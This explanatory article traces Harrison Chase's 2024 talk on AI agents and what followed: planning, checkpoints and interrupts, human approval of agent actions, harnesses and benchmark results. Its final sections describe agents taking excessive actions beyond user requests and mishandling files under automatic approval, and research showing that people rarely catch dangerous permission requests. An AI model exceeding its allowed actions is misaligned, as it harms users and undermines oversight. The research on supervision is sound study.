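# Harrison Chase's 2024 talk "What's next for AI agents"

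## What did Chase say in the talk, and who took it up?

Harrison Chase is the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, a San Francisco company that makes software for building AI agents. On 20 March 2024 he gave a talk of about six minutes, "What's next for AI agents", at AI Ascent, an event that the investment firm Sequoia Capital held in San Francisco. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024), 100 founders and researchers attended, and the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Andrew Ng of AI Fund. Chase said developers needed to work on planning, user experience and memory before people could rely on agents in real use.

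An agent, in this sense, is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly decides what to do next, acts through tools such as a web search or a file editor, and receives the result. An LLM is an AI system trained to predict text, which can answer questions and choose actions on request. LangChain began as a free toolkit for connecting LLMs to outside data and tools. Sequoia partner Sonya Huang describes it in *Partnering with LangChain* as a nights-and-weekends project that Chase started while working as a machine-learning engineer at Robust Intelligence. His colleague Ankush Gola soon joined him as co-founder. Chase (2025) writes in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* that he had no company and no grand plan when he put the first code online, about a month before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

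### An LLM in a loop

Chase described the simplest agent as an LLM running in a "for loop", a programmer's term for instructions that a computer repeats. The program asks the LLM what to do, does it, and repeats this until the LLM decides that the task is done. *LangGraph* (2024), LangChain's announcement of a new software library, had already used the same phrase two months earlier and divided the loop into two steps. In the first, the LLM picks either an action or a final reply. In the second, the program carries out the action and returns to the first step with the result.

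Suppose an employee asks an agent how many days of parental leave the company gives, and the agent's only tool is a search of the staff handbook.

1. The program sends the LLM the question and a description of the search tool. The LLM outputs a structured request to search for "parental leave". Ordinary code runs the search and gets back two pages about holidays.
2. The program sends the LLM everything so far, including the holiday pages, and asks again. The pages don't contain the answer, so the LLM requests a second search, for "maternity and paternity". This time the code finds the right page.
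3. The program asks a third time. The LLM writes an answer and requests no further action, and the loop stops.

In the first two rounds, the LLM writes a structured request and other software acts on it, which developers call tool calling. LangChain's announcement used a similar failed first search to explain why a loop is useful. A program that always searched once and then answered would have had to answer from the holiday pages.

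But the loop relied on the LLM alone to choose the order of the steps and decide when to stop. If it had treated the holiday pages as the answer in the second round, nothing would have caught the mistake, and the employee had no chance to step in. Each round also added text for the LLM to read, and an LLM can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. The agent kept no record of the handbook's odd wording after the loop ended, so the next employee to ask would set off the same failed search. These gaps roughly correspond to planning, user experience and memory.

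LangChain's announcement called the plain loop both the simplest and the most ambitious form of agent, because the LLM makes nearly all the decisions. The best-known example was AutoGPT, an open-source program that became hugely popular and then faded, so Chase's audience had already seen one wave of agents fail. Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, written a few months after the talk, says AutoGPT disappointed because its design was too general and unconstrained to do useful things reliably.

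Chase later settled on a broader definition. In a June 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he said that an agent is an LLM deciding the control flow of an application, meaning which steps run and in what order. By that definition, a program is more of an agent when its developers leave more of those decisions to the LLM.

### What he said

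Chase said that LLMs could not yet reliably plan a sequence of steps, so developers were imposing plans from outside the model. One method was to design the steps in advance, which he called "flow engineering", a term he took from the coding system AlphaCodium. He asked whether such techniques were "short-term hacks or long-term necessary components".

Chase thought nobody had yet found the right user experience for working with agents. In his view, a person still had to supervise an agent, but one that needed too much supervision did little useful work. He singled out a feature of Devin, a coding agent then a week or two old, that let the user go back to an earlier point and edit what the agent had done.

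On memory, Chase distinguished remembering how to do a task from remembering facts about a person. He illustrated the first with an assistant that learned a style of tweet and the second with a journal app. He expected both to be very important for the next generation of agents.

Partway through the planning section, Chase said he had only questions about all three subjects: "I don't have answers". But he framed only planning as a question with two possible answers. He described user experience as a balance that developers hadn't yet struck, and his remarks on memory were closer to a forecast. The talk therefore contains less to judge right or wrong in hindsight than its title suggests.

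Chase did not present the list as his own discovery. He said that earlier speakers had already touched on all three subjects and that his talk made a good roundup. He credited "Andrew", almost certainly Ng, with covering planning, and "Sam", almost certainly Altman, with the idea that AI companies might build planning into the models they sell. "Mike at Zapier" had shown a bot that users could teach by correcting it, and the praise for Devin's rewind feature echoed a post on Twitter. The talk is therefore good evidence of what people building agents in early 2024 thought was missing, but much weaker evidence that Chase saw it before they did.

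This account relies on a transcript, *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, which the speech-recognition program Whisper produced from the video. Whisper got some names wrong, writing LangChain once as "LingChain" and LangSmith, the company's paid product, as "LangSwift". The short phrases quoted here are ordinary English and probably accurate, but the transcript is unreliable for names and fine points of wording.

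### Who took it up

Sequoia posted the video on 29 March, according to Glasp's *What Are AI Agents and How Do They Function?* (2024), a page of automatic notes on it. The first substantial response was Turing Post's *Key Insights from Harrison Chase's Talk on Building Next-Level AI Agents*, a summary in an AI newsletter in early April. It covered the three subjects accurately and added no judgement. Even its framing, "three critical areas of development", matches Sequoia's blurb for the video, which is reproduced in Video Highlight's *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*.

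The YouTube presenter Matthew Berman made a video reacting to the talk. According to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *AI Leader Reveals The Future of AI AGENTS (LangChain CEO)*, he mostly agreed with Chase and argued that agent frameworks would still be useful for coordinating different models even after the models learned to plan. Berman disclosed that he had invested in CrewAI, which makes such a framework.

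A short thread on OpenAI's developer forum, PaulBellow's *LangChain CEO Talks About the FUTURE of AI AGENTS*, probably began with Berman's video, since the opening post repeats Berman's description of it almost word for word. The one substantial reply cited *StateFlow*, a paper by Yiran Wu and colleagues that treats a task as a set of defined stages with rules for moving between them. On two benchmarks, they reported success rates 13% and 28% higher than those of ReAct, a well-known version of the plain loop, at a fifth and a third of the cost. That result bears directly on Chase's planning question, but the person who posted the paper was responding to a second, longer video of Chase in the same thread, and nobody took the argument further.

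Sequoia gave the talk more attention than any outsider did. Its "Goldilocks" article repeated Chase's question about planning, whether hand-built agent designs were a stopgap, and reported his answer as of that summer. He expected LLMs to absorb general reasoning, but thought reasoning specific to one trade or company would still have to be built. Sequoia also put the video on its page about Chase, *Harrison Chase*. At a later AI Ascent, the partner who introduced Chase called him "our very own Harrison Chase", according to Sequoia Capital's *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox ft. Harrison Chase*.

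Chase himself made the most use of the talk. Between July and October 2024 he published five posts on LangChain's blog, each of which opens by citing it. *Planning for Agents* came first, on 20 July. Three posts on user experience followed within three weeks: *UX for Agents, Part 1* (chat), *Part 2* (agents that work in the background) and *Part 3* (spreadsheets and other formats). The last post, *Memory for agents*, appeared on 19 October. On stage Chase had introduced planning, user experience and memory as areas that excited him, but in the posts he called them "three limitations for agents". The posts also include definitions, examples and his own tentative answers, which the talk had left out, so they are the better guide to what he believed in 2024.

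There seems to have been little independent criticism of the talk that year. None of the responses above disputes it, and two of the parties, Sequoia and Berman, had invested in companies that make agent tools. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that Chase was right, because the talk was a six-minute list of open questions, most of which other speakers had already raised that day, and it gave critics little to dispute.

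### LangChain's stake, and what came before the talk

LangChain sells tools for the problems that Chase described. Deutscher (2026) explains in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* that the company gives away three open-source products: the original LangChain toolkit; LangGraph, which lets developers lay out an agent's steps; and Deep Agents, which adds features for longer and harder work. It earns its revenue from LangSmith, a paid suite for building, testing and monitoring agents.

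Sequoia had a stake in LangChain too. On 15 February 2024, five weeks before the talk, Gola announced a $25 million investment round led by Sequoia and the release of LangSmith to all customers (*Announcing the General Availability of LangSmith and Our Series A*, 2024). Huang's *LangChain* (October 2025) dates the round to early 2023 but gives the same usage figures as the 2024 announcement, so the year is probably a slip. The person who introduced Chase at AI Ascent asked who in the room used LangChain, saw almost every hand go up, and told the rest to open their laptops and install it.

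LangChain has raised two large funding rounds since the talk. Goldman (2025), in *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*, reported that it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in October 2025. In November 2026 it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, in a round led by Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG, with Sequoia among the existing investors that put in more (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). The company says more than 7,000 organisations now use LangSmith. Chase still explains what LangChain is for in much the same way as he did in 2024: "The agent's behavior is the hard part to control".

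Chase's commercial interest matters most for planning. If LLMs learn to plan unaided, LangGraph, a library for laying out steps by hand, loses one of its main reasons to exist. In his planning post, Chase concluded that custom designs would last, and gave this as the reason for his confidence in LangGraph. He may well have been right and, to his credit, he also raised the opposite possibility on stage, in front of customers and investors.

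Some of LangChain's work on agents predates the talk. The five posts can give the impression that its later products were responses to the talk, because they start from it and mostly end with a LangChain feature. But LangChain released LangGraph on 17 January 2024, two months before AI Ascent. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the LLM or to a tool, and each edge either sets the next step or lets a function choose it, sometimes using an LLM. All the steps read and update a shared record of the task. LangChain was already offering an example in which the agent waited for a person before using a tool, and it planned to add more control over such pauses and ready-made versions of planning methods from research papers.

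LangChain was also working on memory before the talk. A post on its blog, apparently from late 2023, describes adding long-term memory to OpenGPTs, the company's open-source imitation of OpenAI's customisable chatbots. The journal app from the talk was released eight days after it, on 28 March. *LangFriend* (2024), the LangChain post that released the app, repeats the talk's example, in which the app remembers that its user likes Italian food. Chase was describing work that his company had already begun, so where a later LangChain product matches the talk, both probably came from the same plans and customer requests.

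## Can a model plan for itself, or must engineers plan for it?

In the simple agent loop, the program prompts the LLM only for its next action, not for a plan, so the LLM has to work out the remaining steps again each time. Chase thought the models of early 2024 could not do this reliably. In *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, he left open whether developers' planning aids were "short-term hacks" or would always be needed.

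### Why long tasks fail

A capable model can still make a poor agent because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete a five-step task about 77% of the time, but a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 20 steps 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right. Real agents recover from some mistakes, for example when a failed search leads to a better one, so these figures are probably too pessimistic.

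In his July 2024 post on planning, Chase gave two further reasons. The first is that the LLM has to reason about a distant goal and then choose one immediate action, which is harder than only choosing an action. The second is that the LLM can get "distracted" as results fill the context window. After 15 searches of a staff handbook, the employee's question is one line above many pages of irrelevant policy.

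Chase admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Benchmarks existed for single tool calls, but he knew of no good general measure of planning, and he advised developers to build their own tests. Sequoia Capital's "Goldilocks" essay put the state of the art at the time on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 12–13%. That low score fits his account, but it could come from bad planning, bad coding or both.

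### Planning aids and flow engineering

Chase recommended first checking that the prompt contains the information the LLM needs, and then changing the agent's "cognitive architecture". *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024) defines this term as the flow of code, prompts and LLM calls that turns a user's request into an action or an answer. Chase credited the term to Flo Crivello and later acknowledged that cognitive scientists had long used it for something else.

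He arranged these architectures by how much they let the LLM decide. It decides nothing in ordinary code, and gets more say in a single LLM call, then a fixed chain of calls, then a router, where it picks a branch. A "state machine" adds a loop to the router, and a fully autonomous agent can change its own prompts, tools or code. The "Goldilocks" essay recommended the middle of this range but called it the hardest part to build, because the developer has to let the LLM make real decisions while keeping control of the overall flow.

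Some planning aids work for any task. In "plan and solve", the LLM writes a complete plan and then carries out each step. In Reflexion, it finishes the task and then checks its work. With the handbook, the LLM might plan by listing every heading that could cover parental leave before searching, and reflect by checking that the page it found applies to this employee. Chase thought such methods helped but were often too general for practical use. The agents he saw in real use followed steps their developers had designed for one kind of work.

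His example of this was AlphaCodium, a system for solving competitive programming problems. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, led an LLM through a fixed series of stages, an approach they called flow engineering:

1. The LLM restates the problem in bullet points, including its goal, inputs, outputs and constraints.
2. It explains why each sample input that comes with the problem produces its sample output.
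3. It describes two or three possible solutions in words and ranks them.
4. It writes six to eight more tests, aimed at cases that the samples miss.
5. It turns a solution into code, and ordinary software runs the code on some of the tests. This repeats until a version passes or the attempts run out, in which case the version with the closest output goes forward.
6. The software runs the code on the sample tests, and the LLM repairs any failures using the error messages.
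7. The same cycle of running and repairing continues on the tests that the LLM wrote.

The design relies on useful tests being easier to write than a solution to the problem. But some of the LLM's tests will be wrong, and a correct program will fail a wrong test. Ridnik and colleagues found that an LLM often answered wrongly when asked whether the code or the test was at fault. So they used "test anchors". The sample tests, which are known to be correct, are the first anchors, and every new test that the code passes becomes another. When the code fails a new test, the LLM tries to repair it, but the repaired code must still pass all the anchors. A wrong test can still waste some effort, but it is less likely to make the LLM break a working program.

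They tested the flow on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems with about 200 hidden tests each, and allowed five solutions per problem. On 107 validation problems, GPT-4 solved 19% with a single well-designed prompt and 44% with the flow. On 165 test problems, it solved 12% with the prompt and 29% with the flow. The older GPT-3.5 solved 17% of the test problems with the flow, more than GPT-4 did without it. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, because those problems appeared after its training data ended, according to *Official Implementation*, the notes published with the code.

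This was a large gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a fixed route. The flow used 15–20 LLM calls per solution, while the single prompt used one, with no way to run the code. Some of the gain must have come from extra attempts and real error messages, which a plain loop with a code-running tool would also have had. Ridnik and colleagues did not test such a loop, which would have been the most useful comparison for Chase's question.

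Chase thought the engineers behind AlphaCodium had taken over the planning. They decided in advance that a good programmer writes tests, then writes code, then repairs it, and they put that order into software instead of a prompt, which the LLM might ignore or misunderstand. He called this "a little bit of a crutch". It also limits what the system can do. Chase pointed out, for example, that AlphaCodium's flow would not help anyone write an essay.

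### How Chase's answer changed

In the summer of 2024, Chase predicted that models would take over general planning but not planning specific to one business. On Sequoia Capital's podcast in June, he doubted that models would plan so well that the best agent would be a plain loop with every constraint written in the prompt. He argued that if step B must always follow step A, putting that order in code is cheaper than asking an LLM each time and guarantees the result.

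By the following spring, Chase had softened a little. In *How to think about agent frameworks* (2025), he accepted that a plain loop would be enough for some applications, but probably only where the model had trained on a lot of data specific to the task. His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He expected most business tasks to be too specific to each company for this, since Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support in their own way.

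Three months later he was building a general-purpose loop himself. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had impressed him because people were using it for much more than code, and he spent a weekend writing an open-source package that imitated its design. Chase (2025), in *Deep Agents*, wrote that the core was still an LLM calling tools in a loop, with four additions:

- **A to-do list tool.** The LLM writes and updates a list of tasks, but the tool itself carries out nothing. Its only effect is to put the plan back into the context window, where the LLM will read it again.
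- **Sub-agents.** The main agent hands part of the work to another agent, which has its own context window and returns only its final answer.
- **A file system.** The agent saves notes and results there and reads them again when it needs them.
- **A long prompt.** This contains detailed instructions and examples of how to use the tools.

Most of these additions deal with the two problems Chase described in 2024. The to-do list helps the model keep track of its long-term goal, and the sub-agents and files keep the context window from filling up. An engineer still designs all of this, but the LLM now writes the plan. LangChain calls such a package a harness, meaning ready-made software that gives a model tools, instructions and files while it runs in a loop.

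In a January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that running an LLM in a loop "was the core idea of agents all along. And we're finally there." LangChain had noticed the change in June or July 2025, when Claude Code, Deep Research and the general-purpose agent Manus all became popular using the same basic loop. Developers were now putting details of a task into tools and written instructions instead of building them into a graph. He thought the complexity was the same as before but was now expressed in ordinary language.

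Chase still thought the harness took a lot of engineering. In LangChain's own harness, a sub-agent would sometimes finish a long piece of work and reply with something like "look at my work above". The main agent received only that last message, so the developers had to write prompts telling sub-agents to put everything in their final answer. He also thought agents were best used to produce first drafts for a person to check, because they were still far from fully reliable.

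Chase also changed his explanation of AutoGPT's failure. In 2024, he and Sequoia blamed its unconstrained design. In a 2026 podcast reported by VentureBeat, he said that AutoGPT had the same architecture as today's top agents, but that the models had not been good enough to run it. If he is right, many of the hand-built routes of 2024 compensated for weak models, which makes them much closer to "short-term hacks" than he had forecast.

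### Will better models make the structure unnecessary?

The opposing view is that engineers should expect to throw most of this structure away. Hand-built routes make up for a model's weaknesses, but when a better model arrives, those routes stop it from doing things its developers didn't foresee. There was already a precedent in 2024. The "Goldilocks" essay noted that developers had once prompted LLMs to reason step by step, until AI companies built that behavior into the models.

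Chase gave his bluntest reply in *Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026), where he denied that models would absorb the scaffolding, the software around them. He conceded that much of the scaffolding of 2023 was no longer needed, but said other kinds had replaced it. He argued that an agent is by definition an LLM interacting with tools and data, so some system must always connect them. He cited the 512,000 lines of leaked Claude Code source code as evidence that even a company with some of the best models was investing heavily in the harness around them.

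This reply is right about harnesses but mostly doesn't address the planning question. An agent that needs software to connect it to its tools will still need that software whether or not anyone plans its steps by hand. The size of Claude Code doesn't settle the question either, since a product can need a lot of code for its interface, permissions and file handling. The concession about 2023 also supports much of the opposing case. And the reply is convenient for LangChain, which makes a harness.

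He and his colleague Sydney Runkle gave a better answer in July, in *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* (Runkle and Chase, 2026). They recommended graphs for work whose steps are known in advance and a harness for work whose steps are not. Their example of the first was an agent that answers questions from a company's documents. It always classifies the question, searches and then writes an answer, so code can set that order and leave only the judgement within each stage to an LLM. A graph also suits a compliance process that requires approval before any outside action, because the company wants a guarantee that the approval happens.

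Open-ended research is different because each finding changes what to look for next. LangChain built its early research agents as predefined graphs and later moved them to a freer loop. GPT Researcher, a popular open-source research agent, also replaced its graph with Deep Agents. Both moves support the opposing view, that a model can plan for itself, and LangChain reported them even though it makes the graph software that both projects moved away from.

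Graphs and loops are also easier to combine than the argument suggests. In early LangGraph designs, each node held ordinary code or a single LLM call. Runkle and Chase say agents are now reliable enough for a node to hold a complete agent with its own loop. In one LangChain system, engineers set the order of the steps. Fixed code handles a request from the chat program Slack, a single LLM call classifies it, and full agents plan and make the edits to the documentation.

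Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has told developers to abandon fixed routes, although both would gain if models made other companies' frameworks unnecessary. In guides that Chase quoted in his April 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that "a deterministic solution may suffice", and Anthropic advised starting with the simplest design that works. So the practical dispute is about how many tasks still need a fixed route, a number that has probably fallen a lot since 2024.

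### Longer tasks, but not yet reliable ones

The best evidence that models now cope with longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on mainly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

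These figures do not measure planning separately. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributed the earlier gains to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability. But a model that lost track of its goal after a few steps could not do a day's work, so the weakness Chase described in 2024 has clearly shrunk.

Succeeding half the time is not reliable, though. In the original paper, horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to a little over five hours. Most companies would want more than 80% success before leaving an agent alone. If failures occurred at a constant rate, as in the 95% calculation, the same model would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

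The exact horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts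 in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons the two companies saw in their own work. The estimates are not METR's own measurements, but the size of the gap is a good reason not to assume that the "27 hours" figure applies to office work.

Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, shows how much the harness matters. Its leaderboard lists several models twice, once in a harness from the model's own maker and once in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness. Terminal-Bench staff ran and verified these results on version 2.1, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points:

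| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The harness clearly matters for some models, and the model maker's own harness isn't always the better one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did much worse in Google's harness. But a better model usually helped more than a change of harness. Moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the same harness added about nine points, roughly twice what either model gained from switching harnesses.

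A few older gaps were far larger. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives GPT-5.4 a score of 77.3% in OpenAI's harness and 54.8% in Terminus 2, a gap of more than 22 points. For its successor, GPT-5.5, the gap was about five points. This fits the idea that better models depend less on their harness, but one pair of models is weak evidence, and scores above 80% leave less room for a gap.

Comparisons from before May 2026 need particular care. Terminal-Bench (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including instructions that did not match the tests. The repairs raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 58% to 70.1% in Claude Code but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, so Claude Code became the higher-scoring harness. Chase had used version 2.0 in his January interview to argue that harnesses make a difference and that the AI companies don't necessarily build the best ones,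 and the corrected results still support both points.

Terminal-Bench also can't settle the argument over graphs, because it compares general-purpose harnesses with each other, not a plain loop with a route designed for the task. Runkle and Chase say a graph makes suitable work "cheaper, faster, and more predictable", which is plausible, but they give no measurements. A fair test would have a current model do the same predictable job, such as answering support questions, once with a fixed route and once with a plain loop, and compare the cost and the number of errors.

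## When should a person step in, and how?

In *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, Chase called the trade-off between too little and too much supervision a "weird balance" and offered no rule for striking it. If an agent does an hour of someone's work but stops 20 times for two minutes of their attention, it saves them 20 minutes. If it stops only three times, it saves them 54 minutes, but a mistake that takes longer than that to fix would cancel the saving.

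Devin's rewind feature, which also let users change the information the agent was working from, eases this trade-off because people who can fix a mistake afterwards have less need to approve every step.

### An error at step 4 of 10

Chase explained the idea in his August 2024 post on background agents. A user reviews an agent's ten steps and finds a wrong choice at step 4. Starting again would discard three good steps, and correcting only the final answer could leave other errors caused by that choice. So the user goes back to step 4, corrects it and has the agent redo the later steps.

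Chase listed three ways to correct a badly written tool call. The table applies them to an agent that is preparing an employee's leave plan and searches last year's staff handbook at step 4.

| What the user does | What the LLM reads when it resumes | Does it see its mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the correct search request | A record in which the LLM seems to have made the correct request itself | No |
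| Tells the agent to search this year's edition, not last year's | Its old request, followed by the user's comment | Yes |
| Adds "use this year's edition" to the agent's instructions and reruns step 4 | The new instructions, without the old request | No |

Chase didn't say which worked best. Writing the request yourself is the surest way to fix step 4, because the LLM doesn't generate it. But you need to know exactly what input the tool accepts, and the agent may make the same mistake at step 7. Telling the agent what was wrong takes less expertise, but the bad request stays in the context window and could cause errors later. New instructions also apply to the later steps, but the LLM has to redo step 4 and could get it wrong in some other way.

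### Checkpoints and interrupts

All three corrections depend on checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, including its messages and tool results. LangGraph saves one after each node, or step, of its graph, so it can, for example, load the copy from the end of step 3 and start again from there.

Checkpoints also let an agent stop and wait for a person. LangGraph has a function for this called "interrupt", and LangChain's documentation explains how it works:

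1. The developer calls the function at the point where the agent needs a person, for example just before it sends an email. The call contains whatever the person needs to see, such as the draft.
2. LangGraph saves the agent's state and passes the draft to the application, which shows it to the user.
3. The agent waits for as long as the user takes to answer.
4. The application sends back the answer with the identifier of the saved run. LangGraph loads the state and continues, using the answer as the result of the call.

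When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the whole node again from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused. If the node adds a record to a customer database and then pauses for approval, it may add the record twice. The documentation advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them harmless to repeat. It also warns that conditions may have changed during a long pause, so an agent approved to buy something should check the price and stock again.

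A more serious limit of rewinding is that a checkpoint restores only the agent's own records, not the outside world. If the agent emailed a client at step 6, going back to step 4 removes the email from the agent's history but not from the client's inbox, and the rerun may send a second one. Rewinding is much more useful for code, which is easy to restore, than for messages and payments. A person has to step in before the agent sends a message or makes a payment.

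### From chat to an inbox

Chat makes a person start every task and, often, wait for it to finish. In his first post on user experience, Chase asked whether people would sit and watch an agent through a long job. In his next post, he proposed moving them from "in-the-loop" to "on-the-loop". The agent would work in the background and show every step, and the user could pause it, give feedback and let it continue. He expected people to accept longer waits from a background agent, which would give it time to work more carefully. One person could also run several at once.

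But someone with several agents running is unlikely to read every step, so the agents also need a way to ask for help. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, described agents that respond to a stream of events, such as incoming email, and can handle several events at the same time. His example was an email assistant that he had built and used himself. It involved him in three ways:

- **Notify.** It flagged a document that needed his signature, because it couldn't sign the document itself.
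- **Question.** It asked whether he wanted to go to a conference, because nothing in its instructions could tell it.
- **Review.** It drafted a reply and waited for him to approve it, edit it or say what to change.

Chase suggested writing human review of dangerous actions into the code, so that it doesn't depend on the LLM to request it. He wanted the same kind of guarantee from fixed routes in planning.

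The assistant first contacted Chase through Slack, but unanswered messages piled up and were hard to track. LangChain then built the Agent Inbox, a separate screen listing everything agents need a person to handle. Its design combines an email inbox with a customer support ticketing system. Chase had already noticed in 2024 that this was really an inbox for people to help agents, which he called "a bit of a chilling thought".

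Chase said that keeping people involved lowers the stakes of a mistake, builds trust because colleagues also ask each other questions, and gives the agent feedback to learn from. In his 2025 AI Ascent talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he added that it improves results. Deep Research, for example, asks clarifying questions before it starts. He also stressed that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous".

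Chase overstated the first reason. He wrote in January 2025 that with compulsory approval, "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". That is true only if the person reads each draft carefully. He gave no figures for how often he changed or rejected the assistant's drafts, so his example explains the design but doesn't show how well it works.

### Reversible actions and first drafts

By mid-2025 Chase had put the trade-off into a formula. Chase (2025), in *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, credited many of the talk's ideas to a conversation with the creator of GPT Researcher. He argued that an agent is worth using when

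*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *C* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *V* is the value of a success, *C* is the cost of a failure and *R* is the cost of running it. Chase admitted that this was basic, but it does show how supervision can pay off without making the agent any better, by lowering *C*.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a success is worth $20, a failure costs $300 and each run costs $1. On average it loses $13 per task. If a person reviews each run, at a cost of $3 in time, and catches 80% of the failures before they do damage, the agent gains an average of $8 per task.

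To limit the damage when an agent fails, Chase recommended making its actions easy to reverse and having a person approve them before they take effect. Replit's coding agent saves a new version every time it changes a file, so the user can always go back to an earlier one. Many coding agents also submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can check before they enter the main code. He thought this was part of why coding was one of the first areas where agents became useful.

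Chase still didn't want people to approve everything. Answering a question after the talk, he said that a person at every step "doesn't provide any value", because each step is so small. He preferred agents that do a lot of work and hand over a first draft. He repeated this advice in his January 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, giving customer support at Klarna as one example. When the first automated reply fails there, an agent writes a report on the case for the employee who takes over.

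An agent that writes a first draft interrupts the person far less, but leaves more to check at the end. Having it draft a long research report may save little time if the reader has to verify every claim. The approach works best when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as it often is for a short email or code with good tests.

### Do people check what they approve?

Most of the data on approvals comes from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. That figure by itself doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. The same article reports more worrying results from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.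 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the review in the $20 example caught only 13.6% of failures, the agent would lose about $12 per task, slightly less than the $13 it lost with no review.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code. But independent research points the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee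 complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People who don't work in software may do no better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people without professional software backgrounds could control an agent by writing rules in advance. The simulated agent sometimes went beyond the user's request. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' rules blocked fewer of these excessive actions than either asking the user to approve each action or leaving the review to an AI model. The participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

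There are other causes besides fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work. Some requests also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

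So the balance is harder to strike than Chase suggested in 2024. He described too much supervision as a waste of time, but it can also be less safe, because people pay less attention to each request. The research gives some support to his later advice about first drafts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to act. They evidently look more closely at plans, although they may reject many as a matter of taste and still miss serious errors.

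### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users seem to be moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop. Anthropic studied millions of interactions in early 2026, and The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and says that interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the same pattern. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike giving an agent freedom stop using the product early.

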